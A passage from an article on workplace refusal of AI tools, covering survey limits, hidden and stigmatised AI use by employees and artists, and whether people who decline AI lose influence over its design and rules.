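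Giray and colleagues' figures for software engineers are inconclusive. AI use ranged from 55 percent in sub-Saharan Africa to 90 percent in Latin America, but the survey included only nine people from sub-Saharan Africa, and all the Latin American respondents were in Brazil. The survey also didn't measure how strongly people in each region objected to AI.

A better test would measure objections in many similar workplaces before a tool arrives, and then track use. Without that, researchers can't use a survey to distinguish people who avoid AI because they object from people who came to object because the tool didn't help them.

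### Hidden use

Some people who say they don't use AI do use it. In Yu and colleagues' study, one of the two interviewees from the legal field said it was now "a little shameful" even to use ChatGPT for legal work. Artists can face a much worse penalty. One told Jiang and colleagues that being caught with AI art was "a death sentence as an illustrator in any serious field", because art directors would blacklist the person. Some artists who don't use AI record themselves at work to prove it.

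In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than half of the employees who used AI admitted to concealing it in some way, such as presenting its output as their own work. They told an anonymous survey what they hadn't told their employers, so a manager who asks staff openly whether they use AI will get a much less reliable answer than a survey like Gallup's. But even anonymous surveys will miss people who don't trust the promise of anonymity.

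Surveys are likely to exaggerate non-use most in the professions where refusal seems strongest, because more people lie about using AI where it is stigmatized. Suppose 85 percent of a profession say they never use AI, and one in ten of them is lying. The true figure is then about 77 percent. If half of a less hostile profession say the same and one in fifty of them is lying, the true figure is 49 percent.

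People also use AI without knowing it. Someone who sincerely reports never using it may read the AI summaries above search results every day. Where employers demand AI use, staff may overstate it. Usage logs would reveal some of this misreporting, but not work an employee does with a private chatbot account on her own phone.

Hidden use also weakens refusal as a form of pressure. If half the apparent refusers are secretly using the tool, a manager who tests their refusal will find that work continues much as before.

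### Do refusers lose influence over AI?

A common argument against refusal is that people who don't use a technology have little say in how it develops. Developers learn from their users, and managers who need rules for a tool tend to ask the staff who know it best. Tali Otmani recommends that confident users set an example for their colleagues and contribute to universities' guidelines on AI.

The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers can leave (exit) or complain (voice). If those who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses the people who would have complained most effectively. Similarly, the nurses who refuse an AI tool may be the ones who would have noticed its most dangerous mistakes.

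Some studies of AI at work collect little information from people who decline to use it. Moss and colleagues studied why AI tools fail professionals, but they chose their 15 interviewees from 235 eligible people partly for their frequent use of AI. O'Brien and colleagues asked users detailed questions about AI tools, while non-users answered one open question about their reasons before their survey ended. Jiang and colleagues warn that the artists most critical of AI may be unlikely to join studies about using it. Developers who rely on such research will hear mostly from people who have found an acceptable way to use the tools.

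There is less evidence that refusal itself reduces people's influence. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 57 percent of artists felt AI had reduced their individual power to negotiate, but a client who can generate an image for almost nothing has less need for any illustrator, including one who uses AI. Only 12 percent of the artists belonged to a union, so few could have bargained over AI through a contract, whether or not they used it.

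Defenders of refusal reply that it is a kind of feedback, much as Bauer compared resistance to pain. Yu and colleagues advise developers to find out, before building a tool, whether professionals are likely to use it and what would put them off. Tali Otmani wants universities to treat critics' objections as a resource when writing their rules. Neither study tested whether following its advice leads to better tools.

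Feedback is useful only if the developer can tell what it means. The scientists who didn't use AI were split almost evenly among five reasons. A company that knew only that 210 scientists weren't using its product couldn't tell whether to fix bugs, cut energy use or leave the scientists alone.

Users who complain can't be sure of having an effect either. In Yu and colleagues' study, a public-health worker asked a model for ways to explain vaccines to different communities. For Black Americans, it suggested comparing vaccines to a bulletproof vest. When the worker tried again later, the model no longer did this. Somebody had presumably fixed the problem, but nothing shows whether a user's complaint, a refusal or the company's own testing prompted the fix.

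People who refuse a tool can have more influence over the rules for its use than over its design. Most conventions ban AI art from the areas where artists sell their work, according to one artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey, and some clients choose illustrators because they don't use AI. People can argue for such a ban without being skilled at using an image generator, but getting a particular fault fixed usually takes someone who knows the tool well enough to describe the problem. At the third hospital in Lapointe and Rivard's study, for example, the trainee doctors who got the pharmacy module fixed had been using it.
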